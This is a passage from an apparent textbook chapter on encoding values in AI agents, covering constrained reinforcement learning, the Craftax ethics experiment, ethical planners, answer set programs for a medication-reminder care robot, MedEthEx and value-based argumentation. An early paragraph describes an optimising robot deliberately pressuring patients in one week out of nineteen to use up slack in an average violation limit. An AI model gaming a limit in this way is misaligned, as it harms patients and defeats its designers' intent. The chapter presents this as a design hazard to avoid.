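*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern with a different utility function, the sum of the logarithms of the two returns, which ranks outcomes by the product of the returns. In its example, each of two extreme actions gives a product of 9 and a middle action gives 16. A weighted sum selects an extreme action. SER selects an even lottery between the extremes, because the product of the lottery's average returns is 25. ESR selects the middle action, because its product of 16 is higher than the 9 from either outcome of the lottery.

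The order matters for limits too. If the robot must maximise autonomy while keeping average health at 4 or more, it can accept on 60% of evenings and notify on 40%. This averages 6 for autonomy and 4 for health, which is better than reminding every evening. But on the evenings when it accepts, nobody follows up the missed dose. If health must reach 4 every evening, the robot can't mix actions this way, so it reminds the patient.

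An optimising agent will also use up any slack in a limit on an average, even if the slack was meant for accidents. In the ward example, the honest robot secured 7 doses a week with an average of 0.1 accidental violations, and the pressuring robot secured 10 doses with two violations. Suppose the designers allow an average of 0.2 violations a week to leave room for accidents. The best policy is then to behave honestly in 18 weeks out of 19 and deliberately pressure patients in the remaining one, which brings the average to exactly 0.2.

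*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) repeats advice from Roijers and colleagues on choosing between SER and ESR. SER suits a policy that will run many times and whose returns accumulate across episodes. ESR suits a policy that will run only a few times, or whose returns don't accumulate. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose employer doesn't mind an occasional late arrival if the average is good. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to be on time for each journey.

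Medicine often resembles the second job. A patient may have only one chance at a treatment, and Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a system that picked their medicine at random. The average over a month may be all that matters for a vitamin pill, but if a patient misses a dose of a heart drug on Monday, a follow-up on Tuesday doesn't undo the harm. Averaging across patients is even worse, because if the system overrules one patient and neglects another, neither gets a balance of autonomy and health.

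ESR protects people only within what the designers count as an episode. Suppose an episode covers two doses instead of one. If the robot accepts the first refusal and notifies the nurse about the second, the episode's total is (10, 10). Two reminders give (8, 8). Alternating between the extremes therefore scores higher than reminding the patient each time, even under ESR. To protect the patient at every dose, the designers must count each dose as an episode.

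The two-dose robot's state must also include the totals so far. Notifying about the second dose is a good choice if the robot accepted the first refusal, but if it notified about the first dose, notifying again would leave autonomy at 0. In Kim and colleagues' example, too, changing the reward already received changes the best next action.

### How agents learn to keep a limit

Learning algorithms often handle a limit by turning it back into a weighted sum. For one limit, the agent maximises

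V₀ + λ(V₁ − c₁)

where the multiplier λ is a weight that the algorithm adjusts. It raises λ when the agent falls short of the required level and lowers it when the agent exceeds it. This formula is called the Lagrangian, and it spares the designers from finding the weight by hand.

For the robot with an average health limit of 4, accepting has a score of 10 − 4λ, reminding has a score of 4, and notifying the nurse has a score of 6λ. Accepting is best when λ is below 1, and notifying is best when λ is above 1. Each acceptance leaves health 4 points below the limit and raises λ, while each notification puts health 6 points above the limit and lowers λ. If the algorithm updates λ in small steps after every evening, λ settles around 1, and the robot accepts about six times for every four times it notifies the nurse. The robot then meets the limit on average but never reminds the patient.

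Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that no fixed λ is enough even for some simple tasks. In their example, an agent moves between a base and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If a step in one region is worth more than a step anywhere else, the agent does best to stay there forever. If steps in both regions are worth less than steps at the base, it returns to the base too often. If all steps are worth the same, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to divide its time correctly.

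Their solution is to keep adjusting the weights after training. The agent learns to behave under many weights and treats the current weights as part of its state. When it neglects a region, the weight on that region rises until the agent goes back. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent's long-run averages meet the limits with probability one and its main reward comes close to the best possible. This guarantee is strong for a patrol robot, but for the patient it covers only the average, so the patient's robot could meet it by alternating between accepting and notifying.

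To make a limit hold in each run, the agent can track how much of its allowance is left. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues that adds this information to the state and sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has exceeded the allowance. But an agent can't prevent every accident, so requiring certainty that the limit will hold can make the care robot stay silent, as a very large weight did.

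### The Craftax experiment

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how much these differences matter in trained agents. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, develops technology and tries to stay alive. They added three dilemmas, each meant to make unethical behaviour profitable:

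- In No Killing, cows, bats and snails are easy food, but killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants instead.
- In Sustainability, wood is valuable, but every unit beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, the agent may kill hostile creatures nearby, but killing one that was more than five tiles away is a violation.

The researchers compared four training methods. The first subtracts 10 points for each violation, and in some versions also ends the episode after the first or fourth. The second multiplies the penalty by a weight, for which they tried five values from 0.1 to 10. The third uses a Lagrangian to limit the average number of violations per episode. The fourth is an ESR method that limits the number in each episode, using the utility function

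u = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v)) × R − ρv

Here R is the game score for the episode, v is the number of violations and k is the number allowed. The function σ is close to 1 when its input is well above zero and close to 0 when well below. The last term is a small penalty for each violation. With k = 1, ρ = 1 and a game score of 34, an episode is worth 32.9 with one violation and −1.9 with two. The second violation therefore removes nearly all the credit for the episode, and good behaviour in other episodes can't restore it.

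The researchers did 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds per setting. They then tested all the agents in the same way, over about 2,400 episodes per setting.

An agent trained without any ethical penalty scored 37.1 on average and killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes. The four methods each cut violations to almost nothing but lost between 5 and 6 points in doing so. They were indistinguishable on average score and average violations. Singh and colleagues expected this, since any point on the best trade-off between two averages is optimal for some weighting.

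The differences appeared in the worst episodes. The table compares No Killing agents with similar average scores. The third column gives the average number of kills in the 10% of episodes with the most kills.

| Training method | Average score | Kills in the worst tenth | Episodes with more than one kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each episode (1 kill) | 34.2 | 1.04 | 0.4% |
| Limit on the average (0.5 kills) | 34.3 | 1.14 | 1.3% |
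| Weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 2.20 | 13.8% |

The weighted agent scored a point higher and killed more often on average, so some of the gap comes from its looser setting. Singh and colleagues also report a weighted agent that scored 32.9, with 1.18 kills in its worst tenth. A weighted agent that scored 34.2 would probably fall between 1.18 and 2.20, which is still worse than 1.04. The advantage over the Lagrangian agent is real but small in this dilemma.

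The ESR agent's advantage came from its objective rather than from its ability to see its running totals. When weighted agents could also see their running totals, their worst episodes were still about as bad as those of ordinary weighted agents with similar scores.

A limit of one kill per episode still allows the agent to kill once, and the ESR agent killed a creature in about half of its episodes (the paper gives both 48% and 56%). Allowing two or four kills made the worst episodes worse without raising the score. When no kills were allowed, the agent almost never killed, and its score fell to 30.9.

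In Sustainability, the gap between the two kinds of limit was much larger. At similar scores, the ESR agent had 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes and the Lagrangian agent had 3.73. This evidence is weaker, though, because the ESR agent broke its limit in 10% of episodes, training collapsed for one of the three seeds, and the penalty for each violation was so close to the value of the extra wood that the agent had little reason to use its allowance.

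The Proportional Force dilemma tested almost nothing, because even the unconstrained agent hardly ever attacked from a distance. But it exposed a problem with learning a utility function from examples. The researchers fitted such a function to pairs of episodes that they had ranked with their own rule. No episode in this dilemma contained more than one violation, and at high game scores the fitted function rated three violations as better than one.

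The experiment supports judging each episode separately when harm in one can't be made up for in another. But it covers only one game with three seeds, and even the best method occasionally exceeded its limit. Singh and colleagues recommend the simpler limit on the average when only long-run totals matter, as with a power budget.

### Planning within moral limits

A planner that already has a model of its task can apply limits without learning by trial and error. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep the task and the ethics in separate parts of the system. A moral principle ρ labels each policy as moral or immoral, and the planner solves

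maximise V^π, subject to ρ(π)

where V^π is how well policy π does at the task. The ethical embedding method finds a penalty large enough to keep the agent from breaking a norm, whereas this planner excludes immoral policies from the start. For the principles in the paper, linear programming can find the best permitted policy.

Svegliato and colleagues turn simplified versions of three ethical theories into such principles:

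- For divine command theory, which bases morality on a god's commands, they list forbidden states. A policy is moral only if it has no chance of entering one.
- For the theory of prima facie duties, which can conflict with each other, they set a penalty for neglecting each duty. The expected total must not exceed a tolerance.
- For virtue ethics, they record examples of good behaviour. The agent may do only what the exemplar did in the same state.

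They tested the planner on a simulated car that tries to cross a city as fast as possible. The car can drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it, and each road has a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. Without an ethical principle, the car speeds along the shortest route. They measure the "price of morality" as the loss in task value compared with this unrestricted car. Since the task reward depends on travel time, this loss roughly reflects how much slower the car is.

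| Principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Never speed, and slow down for heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Duties, tolerance of 3 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Duties, tolerance of 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Copy a cautious driver | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Copy a cautious driver who also avoids highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

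The second and fifth rows are identical, although one principle comes from divine command theory and the other from virtue ethics. Under both, the car's best choice is to drive at the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic. The details of a principle can matter more than the theory behind it, because telling the car to avoid highways and crowded places raised the figure for the second trip from 22% to 94%.

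The principles also differ in that forbidden states are off limits on every trip, while the tolerance for neglected duties applies only to the expected total. With a tolerance of 9, the car therefore sometimes speeds on the first road when there are few pedestrians, choosing its speed partly at random. A designer who wanted a firm ban on speeding would have to use forbidden states.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to make the car follow a set of rules. It could drive too fast for the level of pedestrian traffic at most once per trip on average, and it could never speed in heavy traffic. Each expert did this once by changing the reward and once by specifying duties and a tolerance. All the policies based on duties followed the rules and were as fast as the rules allowed, while most of those based on rewards broke the rules or were needlessly slow. Specifying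 the duties and tolerance took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the reward.

The result is encouraging for limits, but seven people is a very small sample, and the task suited the researchers' method. The experts could enter a rule of "at most once on average" almost directly because it is already a tolerance, whereas they had to find a penalty by trial and error to get the same behaviour from a reward. If the stakeholders had described how they would trade speed against safety, the reward might have been easier to write.

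Sometimes no policy satisfies the principle. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise developers to reconsider its moral implications, then change the task model or the ethical requirements if that is safe. This is more informative than a weighted sum, which would produce a policy without revealing the conflict. But a care robot can't wait for its developers while it is looking after someone, so it needs a fallback, such as calling the nurse.

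Limits also depend on designers anticipating the situations the agent will face. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, criticise single rewards for hiding moral trade-offs, but also find rule-based methods brittle in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations. A health limit of 4 protects the patient only if the health score is right. If the robot has no information that tonight's pill is a new heart drug, it may score a reminder at 4 instead of the correct 1 and treat the limit as met.

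## Writing values as a logic program

Rules don't need scores for health or autonomy because they use facts that are either true or false, such as whether missing tonight's dose would put the patient in danger. Designers still have to decide what counts as danger, but they don't have to say how many points of autonomy avoiding it is worth.

### Reading a short program

In answer set programming (ASP), designers write rules as short statements that end in a full stop. The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and".

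```
refused.
missed :- refused, not taken_later.
:- accept, danger.
{accept; remind; notify} = 1.
```

The first line states the fact that the patient refused the dose. The next line is a rule that counts the dose as missed if the patient refused it and the program cannot derive that the patient took it later. The word "not" is default negation. The line that starts with `:-` is a constraint that removes any solution containing both `accept` and `danger`. The last line is a choice rule that lets the solver pick exactly one of the three actions.

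An answer set has to pass a test, which can be done by hand for small programs without choice rules:

1. Guess a set of conclusions.
2. Delete every rule that has "not X" among its conditions if X is in the guess. Then cross out the "not" conditions that remain.
3. Derive everything that follows from the rules that are left. If the result is exactly the guess, and it breaks no constraint, the guess is an answer set.

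Take a program with two rules:

```
accept :- not report.
report :- not accept.
```

If we guess `accept` alone, we delete the rule for `report` and `accept` becomes a fact, so the guess passes. `report` alone passes in the same way. If we guess both, we delete both rules and nothing follows, so the guess fails. If we guess neither, both rules become facts and both conclusions follow, so that guess fails too. The program therefore has two answer sets.

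### The care robot's program

The refused dose takes one fact, one choice rule and five constraints. The text after each % sign is a comment for human readers.

```
refused.
{accept; remind; notify} = 1.

:- notify, refused, not danger.  % no notifying after a refusal unless there is danger
:- accept, not reminded.         % no accepting a missed dose before one reminder
:- accept, danger.               % no accepting under danger
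:- remind, danger.               % no mere reminding under danger
:- notify, not consent.          % no notifying without consent
```

Here `danger` means missing the dose could seriously harm the patient, `reminded` means the robot has already given one reminder, and `consent` means the patient has agreed to let the robot talk to the nurse. The robot's software adds each of these as a fact when it has evidence for it.

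To solve the program by hand, we take the three actions that the choice rule offers and cross out those that break a constraint.

| Situation | Accept | Remind | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refusal, no danger | No: no reminder yet | Yes | No: no danger |
| Refusal after a reminder, no danger | Yes | Yes | No: no danger |
| Danger, with consent | No: danger | No: danger | Yes |
| Danger, without consent | No: danger | No: danger | No: no consent |

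When a patient refuses for the first time and there is no danger, the program's only answer set has the robot remind the patient. No weighted sum of the two values could produce that choice. Two of the constraints protect autonomy by restricting when the robot may notify, and the other three protect health. Neither value appears in the program, so, like the school-place program, it can apply its rules without containing the reasons for them.

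Once the robot has given a reminder, the program has two answer sets and doesn't rank them. If the robot used the first one its solver found, its choice would depend on the solver's search order. ASP's optimisation statements, covered later, can rank answer sets. The program would also allow a tenth reminder under the same conditions as a second, because it records only whether the robot has given one.

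Danger without consent leaves no answer set at all. The solver reports that the program has no solution, but it doesn't suggest which constraint to relax. An obvious repair is to let danger override the need for consent:

```
:- notify, not consent, not danger.
```

With this change, the consent rule no longer affects a refused dose, because the robot may notify after a refusal only if there is danger, and the changed rule never applies when there is danger. The stakeholders therefore have to decide whether a patient can ever stop the robot from reporting danger. If a competent patient can, the designers should keep the original consent rule and relax the rules against accepting and reminding when there is danger.

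### When a sensor fails

Suppose the robot detects danger through a heart monitor, and the monitor comes unplugged. The software then never adds the fact `danger`, so under default negation the program treats danger as absent. The robot gives a reminder after the first refusal and may accept the next one, just as it would for a patient whose monitor showed a healthy heart.

ASP has a second kind of negation that can tell these situations apart. Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, distinguishes default negation from classical negation, which holds only if the program can derive that a statement is false. In code, `not danger` means "the program cannot derive danger", and `-danger` means "the program can derive that there is no danger". A working monitor can supply `-danger` as a fact, and an unplugged one can't. The designers could then rewrite the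 three constraints that mention danger:

```
:- notify, refused, -danger.
:- accept, not -danger.
:- remind, not -danger.
```

The robot may now accept or remind only if it has evidence that the patient is safe. With a working monitor, all four rows of the table stay the same. If the monitor fails and the patient has consented, the robot notifies the nurse.

The designers have to change all three constraints together. If they rewrote only the rules for accepting and reminding, a failed monitor would leave the agent with no permitted action, because the old rule would still forbid notifying without proof of danger. The repair also means that the agent will call the nurse about a refused vitamin pill if a monitor cable is loose at the time.

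The other two uses of "not" need the same scrutiny. If the consent form fails to load, the robot behaves as if the patient had withheld consent, which protects privacy but can leave the robot without an action to take in an emergency. If the log of reminders is lost, the robot never accepts a refusal and keeps issuing reminders. Stakeholders should have a say in where each "not" goes, because its placement affects who is worse off when information is missing.

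### One lie under three moral theories

The care robot's designers did the moral reasoning themselves and encoded only the results. Other researchers have tried to encode the reasoning itself. Ganascia's test case is a dilemma debated by the philosophers Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant, in which a murderer asks where your friend is hiding and you must either lie or give the friend away.

Ganascia first encodes a theory based on Aristotle, in which an action is unjust if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of an alternative. The program contains the facts that telling the truth leads to murder and that both lying and murder are bad. You lie in half of its answer sets and tell the truth in the other half, because the program doesn't rank lying against murder. Adding one statement, that lying is better than murder, removes every answer set in which you tell the truth.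 The programmer has to supply that ranking, which the theory doesn't justify.

Kant's theory tests whether everyone could follow the same rule, so it needs no rankings. In the program, if you adopt lying as your rule, everyone else does too. A constraint removes any solution in which nobody can be trusted, so you must tell the murderer the truth. The program still allows one other person, Peter, to lie, since you can distrust Peter and still trust others.

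Constant replied that people owe the truth only to those who deserve it. Ganascia writes this as a general rule to tell the truth, with an exception for listeners who don't deserve it. With this exception, lying is the recommended action in every answer set.

This program still compares lying with its alternative, although Ganascia notes that it reaches its answer without an explicit statement that lying is better than denouncing a friend. Under the exception, a listener doesn't deserve the truth if the worst consequence of telling it is worse than a lie. Ganascia's value rules count one thing as worse than another unless it is known to be better. Since neither murder nor lying is known to be better than the other, the rules make each worse than the other. The exception checks only whether murder is worse than a lie. If the programmer had reversed that check, the value rules could have supported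 the opposite conclusion.

### Keeping causes and principles apart

Some programs state directly that a particular action is an intentional killing and then forbid intentional killings. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, object that such programs contain no moral reasoning, because the programmer has already judged each action. Their own ASP framework divides the work among four modules:

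- The action module works out what happens over time. It uses the event calculus, a set of rules for how events start and stop facts.
- The causal module links each event to the facts it brings about, and each fact to the events it makes possible.
- The module of the Good says which events are good or bad, and how much they weigh.
- The module of the Right applies a moral principle and labels each action permissible or impermissible.

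The care robot could use the same structure. Accepting the refusal would leave the dose untaken, an untaken heart drug would make a heart attack possible, and the causal module would trace the attack back to the acceptance. The designers would no longer need a rule that names accepting. A simplified ban on causing serious harm needs only two rules, in which the capital letters stand for any action and any event:

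```
impermissible(A) :- action(A), causes(A,E), serious_harm(E).
permissible(A) :- action(A), not impermissible(A).
```

The second rule, like all the principles in the framework, permits any action the program hasn't shown to be impermissible. If the designers forget to include the fact that two drugs interact, the program will permit an action that combines them.

Berreby and colleagues test the framework on the case of a doctor who must choose between three experimental treatments for a severe disease. They specify each treatment's outcomes for 100 patients.

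| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Gamma has a further complication. Thirty of its cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who died.

Suppose the doctor values helpfulness, so a cure counts as good, a death as bad and no change as neutral. Act utilitarianism permits only the action with the best total. The totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma, so the doctor may give only Gamma. The principle of least bad consequence instead compares each action's worst result. Alpha causes the fewest deaths, 20, so the doctor may give only Alpha, although it kills more patients than it cures.

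A third principle, the doctrine of double effect, permits only Beta. It allows an action with good and bad effects if the good effects outweigh the bad ones and the bad ones are not the means to the good. Alpha does more harm than good, and Gamma uses some patients' deaths to cure others. Gamma has the highest total and fails only because the program tracks causes.

The researchers then replace the module of the Good so that the doctor respects the right to life instead of valuing helpfulness. An event that involves people is now bad if it violates this right and good if it doesn't, so patients whose condition stays the same count as a good result. Alpha's total becomes 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, compared with 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma. Act utilitarianism, though unchanged, now permits only Alpha.

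This is the framework's main strength, because designers can change one assumption and see what difference it makes. But the answers depend on how well each principle is translated into code. The framework's version of Kant's ban on using people merely as a means forbids any action that affects someone in a way the action doesn't aim at. As written, it would forbid a harmless treatment that left one patient unchanged, because the doctor aimed to cure. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is one of many possible translations.

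The framework also doesn't determine what the doctor should do. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi criticise it for judging actions by one principle at a time, with no way to resolve conflicts between principles. That description is fair, but Berreby and colleagues meant only to assess actions and leave the choice to another part of the agent. For a care robot, somebody would have to choose the principle in advance or add a rule for combining the assessments from different principles.

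The 2017 version handles one action per simulation. A successor, *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), covers several actions, simultaneous actions and omissions. Omissions matter in the case of the refused dose because a robot that accepts the refusal may harm the patient by doing nothing.

### Learning rules from experts' cases

MedEthEx, an earlier advice program for health workers, learned its principle for balancing duties from cases that people had already settled, as the Nao robot did. It addresses a dilemma very close to the refused dose. A competent adult has rejected a recommended treatment, and the health worker can either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind.

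*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) scores each action on three duties: to prevent harm, to benefit the patient and to respect autonomy. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction. When a patient refuses treatment, accepting the refusal scores 2 for autonomy if the refusal is fully autonomous and 1 if it is not, while trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

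The dilemma has 18 possible combinations of scores, and the researchers trained the program on four of them. They took the right answers from published work in medical ethics and from the ethicist on their team. The numbers in the table are the right action's scores minus the other action's.

| The patient refuses | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
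| Medicine for the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, in the belief that the cancer is gone | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, because of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

Swapping the two actions in each case gives four negative examples, in which the program should not prefer the first action. For the virus patient, the negative example is (0, 2, −2).

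MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) explains the steps a later system uses. That system starts with a rule so general that it prefers every action to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule covers no negative examples. If this also excludes some positive examples, the system adds another rule for them and repeats the process.

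From the four cases and their reversals, MedEthEx learned to prefer one action to another if any of these conditions holds:

- It is better on autonomy by at least 3.
- It is worse by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.
- It is better on harm by at least 1, and worse on autonomy by no more than 2.
- It is better on benefit by at least 3, and worse on autonomy by no more than 2.

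The third condition covers the chemotherapy patient. Its limit on autonomy excludes the religious patient, for whom trying again would prevent much more harm but would be worse on autonomy by 3. In plain words, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit.

The researchers say that weights are not expressive enough, and the table shows why. Let h, b and a be the weights on harm, benefit and autonomy. The chemotherapy case requires h + b to be greater than a. The antibiotic case requires 3a to be greater than 4(h + b). Together, they require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) say in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that MedEthEx picks the action with the greatest weighted sum, but no such sum could reproduce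 these four answers.

But the result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 for autonomy instead of 2, weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 would give the right answer in all four cases. The learned rules work with the original scale because they can treat a difference of 3 as decisive and a difference of 2 as something to weigh.

MedEthEx also conflicts with the care robot's program. Under MedEthEx, the health worker should accept the religious patient's refusal, even though the patient will probably die. The robot's program forbids accepting a refusal when the patient is in danger, however well the patient understands the risk. To match the experts, the robot's designers would need to add a fact that marks a refusal as fully autonomous and an exception based on that fact. But MedEthEx doesn't include telling a third party as an option, so its cases can't show whether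 the robot should notify the nurse.

Four cases are very few to learn from. The learned rules give an answer for the other 14 combinations, but the 2006 article doesn't report testing those answers on independent experts. The researchers describe part of the second condition as somewhat speculative, because it extends to cases less favourable than the one it came from, but they would keep it until a counterexample appears.

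EthEl applies the same approach to eldercare. It uses a learned principle to decide when to remind a patient to take medication and when to notify an overseer. The Nao robot later made the same kinds of decisions.

GenEth, the later system, also lets ethicists build up the list of relevant features as they go. If they give different answers to two cases with identical scores, the program flags the contradiction. The ethicists then have to name a feature they left out, use a finer scale or change one of their answers. A care team could use this to discover that "danger" covers two things, such as pain tonight and a stroke next month.

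Anderson and Anderson compared GenEth's principles with five ethicists' answers to 28 questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, so the test is weaker evidence about new situations than the total suggests. The ethicists disagreed with the system most about whether to try again after a patient refuses treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for.

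The principles also work outside a questionnaire. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) used one to control both a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

Learned rules can be badly wrong at first. Dyoub and colleagues' 2019 paper proposes a customer-service chatbot that learns rules from a trainer's verdicts. When its only example is an unsupported claim that a product helps people lose weight, it learns the rule that every answer is unethical. After an example of an acceptable answer, it narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence. A care robot that learned this way would need many examples of acceptable behaviour before anyone relied on its prohibitions.

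### Rules about whole plans

The rules so far apply to one action at a time, but some values concern what happens over a whole evening. A patient might want the robot never to wake them, and a nurse might want every missed heart drug followed up eventually. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) expresses such values in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". It sorts the values into strict priority levels and compares plans level by level.

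In one example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which takes time, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. The robot's highest value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second highest is never to annoy anyone. It also has the goal of arriving without delay.

If the goal ranks below both avoiding danger and not annoying people, the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, the designers can rank the goal above not annoying people, and the robot sounds the horn. Near the operating theatre it still asks, because avoiding danger outranks the goal.

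This approach makes comparisons easy to explain, because whenever one plan is better than another, there is a value or set of values that makes it better. Checking which of two plans is better is also fast, but deciding whether any plan satisfies all the values is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves all such problems quickly.

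The planner also assumes that the robot knows its surroundings and that the effect of every action is predictable, which is seldom true of a reminder. It treats each value as either satisfied or not, so a plan that slightly reduces a patient's comfort has to count as comfortable or uncomfortable.

### What the rules can explain

Suppose the daughter asks why the robot didn't call the nurse after the first refusal. The answer set doesn't help much, because it contains `refused` and `remind` but not the constraints that removed the other actions. But the designers can replace `remind` with `notify` and see which constraints it breaks. They can then tell her that the robot may not notify after a refusal unless there is danger, and that the program could not derive any danger.

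*Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) argues that logical proofs can easily be turned into explanations in ordinary language. The school-place program already prints some. Such an explanation gives the daughter something specific to challenge. She might know that the monitor was unplugged, or that her parent had agreed to a call about any missed dose.

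The original program, though, gives the same explanation, "could not derive any danger", whether the monitor showed a healthy heart or showed nothing. To tell these cases apart, the daughter would have to see the monitor's records as well as the rules. The rewritten program is better in this respect because it reminds the patient only if it has the fact `-danger`, and the daughter can ask where that fact came from.

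The derivation also doesn't explain why the robot should call someone only when there is danger. When the robot added up the three stakeholders' scores, notifying scored higher, 17 to 13. The program forbids it anyway. The code doesn't record whether the stakeholders changed their minds, deferred to the patient or were never asked, so the designers would have to record that separately.

The more elaborate systems can explain more. Berreby and colleagues' program can show that Gamma breaks the doctrine of double effect because deaths lead to cures. GenEth can trace a decision to a rule, and the rule to the patients whose cases produced it. A nurse who asks why the robot tried again could hear about the chemotherapy patient and judge whether the comparison is fair. But GenEth cannot justify the experts' verdict on that patient, or explain why the ward should follow those experts instead of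 the people who live and work there.

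## Resolving value conflicts by comparing arguments

The care robot's logic program doesn't record whose values led to its rules. Value-based argumentation keeps both sides of a value conflict in the system as arguments and uses a particular party's ranking of the values to decide which side wins, so anyone who disagrees can see whose ranking was used.

### Arguments and attacks

Phan Minh Dung introduced abstract argumentation in 1995. A framework in Dung's sense is a set of arguments together with a list of which arguments attack which others. A group of arguments is admissible if it passes two tests:

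- No argument in the group attacks another argument in the group.
- Whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member of the group attacks that outside argument.

A preferred extension is an admissible group of arguments that would no longer be admissible if any more were added. The grounded extension is built more cautiously. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds those that they defend, and continues until there is nothing left to add.

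When the patient refuses the dose, there is an argument for notifying the nurse, because the patient's health depends on the dose, and an argument against, because the patient has a right to refuse. The arguments attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument, and the grounded extension is empty. The robot can use Dung's framework to detect the dilemma, but the framework gives it no reason to choose either action.

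### Audiences

Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework, published in 2003, provides a reason for choosing between conflicting arguments by labelling each one with the value it promotes. An audience is a party with a particular ranking of the values. One argument's attack on another succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

| | Autonomy first (patient) | Health first (daughter, nurse) |
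|---|---|---|
| "Notify" attacks "do not notify" | Fails | Succeeds |
| "Do not notify" attacks "notify" | Succeeds | Fails |
| Argument that stands | Do not notify | Notify |

The daughter and the nurse form a single audience here, although their weights differ. The framework also does not account for how much is at stake. The argument for notifying promotes health whether the pill is a vitamin or a heart drug, so it is equally strong in both cases.

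An argument is subjectively acceptable if at least one audience accepts it, and objectively acceptable if every audience does. Both of the robot's arguments are subjectively but not objectively acceptable. The designer can conclude that the stakeholders' disagreement comes from their values, and that somebody has to choose a ranking of those values. The designer can act on an objectively acceptable argument without choosing a ranking.

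Suppose the daughter discovers that the patient mistook the heart drug for a sleeping pill. This factual argument attacks the claim that the patient was exercising a right to refuse. Bench-Capon's approach ranks facts above all values, so the attack succeeds for every audience, and notifying becomes objectively acceptable.

Audiences that rank values differently can also accept the same argument for different reasons, so stakeholders can agree on an argument without agreeing on a ranking. Suppose argument A promotes autonomy, while B and C promote health. A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A. If autonomy comes first, C's attack on A fails and A stands. If health comes first, A's attack on B fails, and B defeats C, which was A's only attacker, so A stands again.

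### The cost of checking every ranking

A program can quickly find which arguments a single audience accepts if no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments that promote the same value. Every successful attack is then either between arguments that promote the same value or from an argument with a higher-ranked value to one with a lower-ranked value. The successful attacks therefore cannot form a cycle, so the program can evaluate the arguments in order, starting with those that nothing defeats.

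Checking all possible audiences is much harder, because the number of rankings grows very fast with the number of values. Two values have two possible rankings, while Schwartz's ten values have 3,628,800. Paul Dunne and Bench-Capon proved in 2004 that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable is NP-complete. It is easy to check whether a given ranking makes the argument acceptable, but no known method finds such a ranking quickly in every case. Deciding whether an argument is objectively acceptable is coNP-complete, which is equally hard in practice. Dunne later showed that deciding subjective acceptability remains NP-complete even if the attacks form a tree.

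These results matter less if the designer knows who the stakeholders are. The care robot's three stakeholders hold only two rankings between them, and the designer can check both. It is harder to tell whether a ranking nobody has stated yet would change the answer.

### Generating arguments from changes of state

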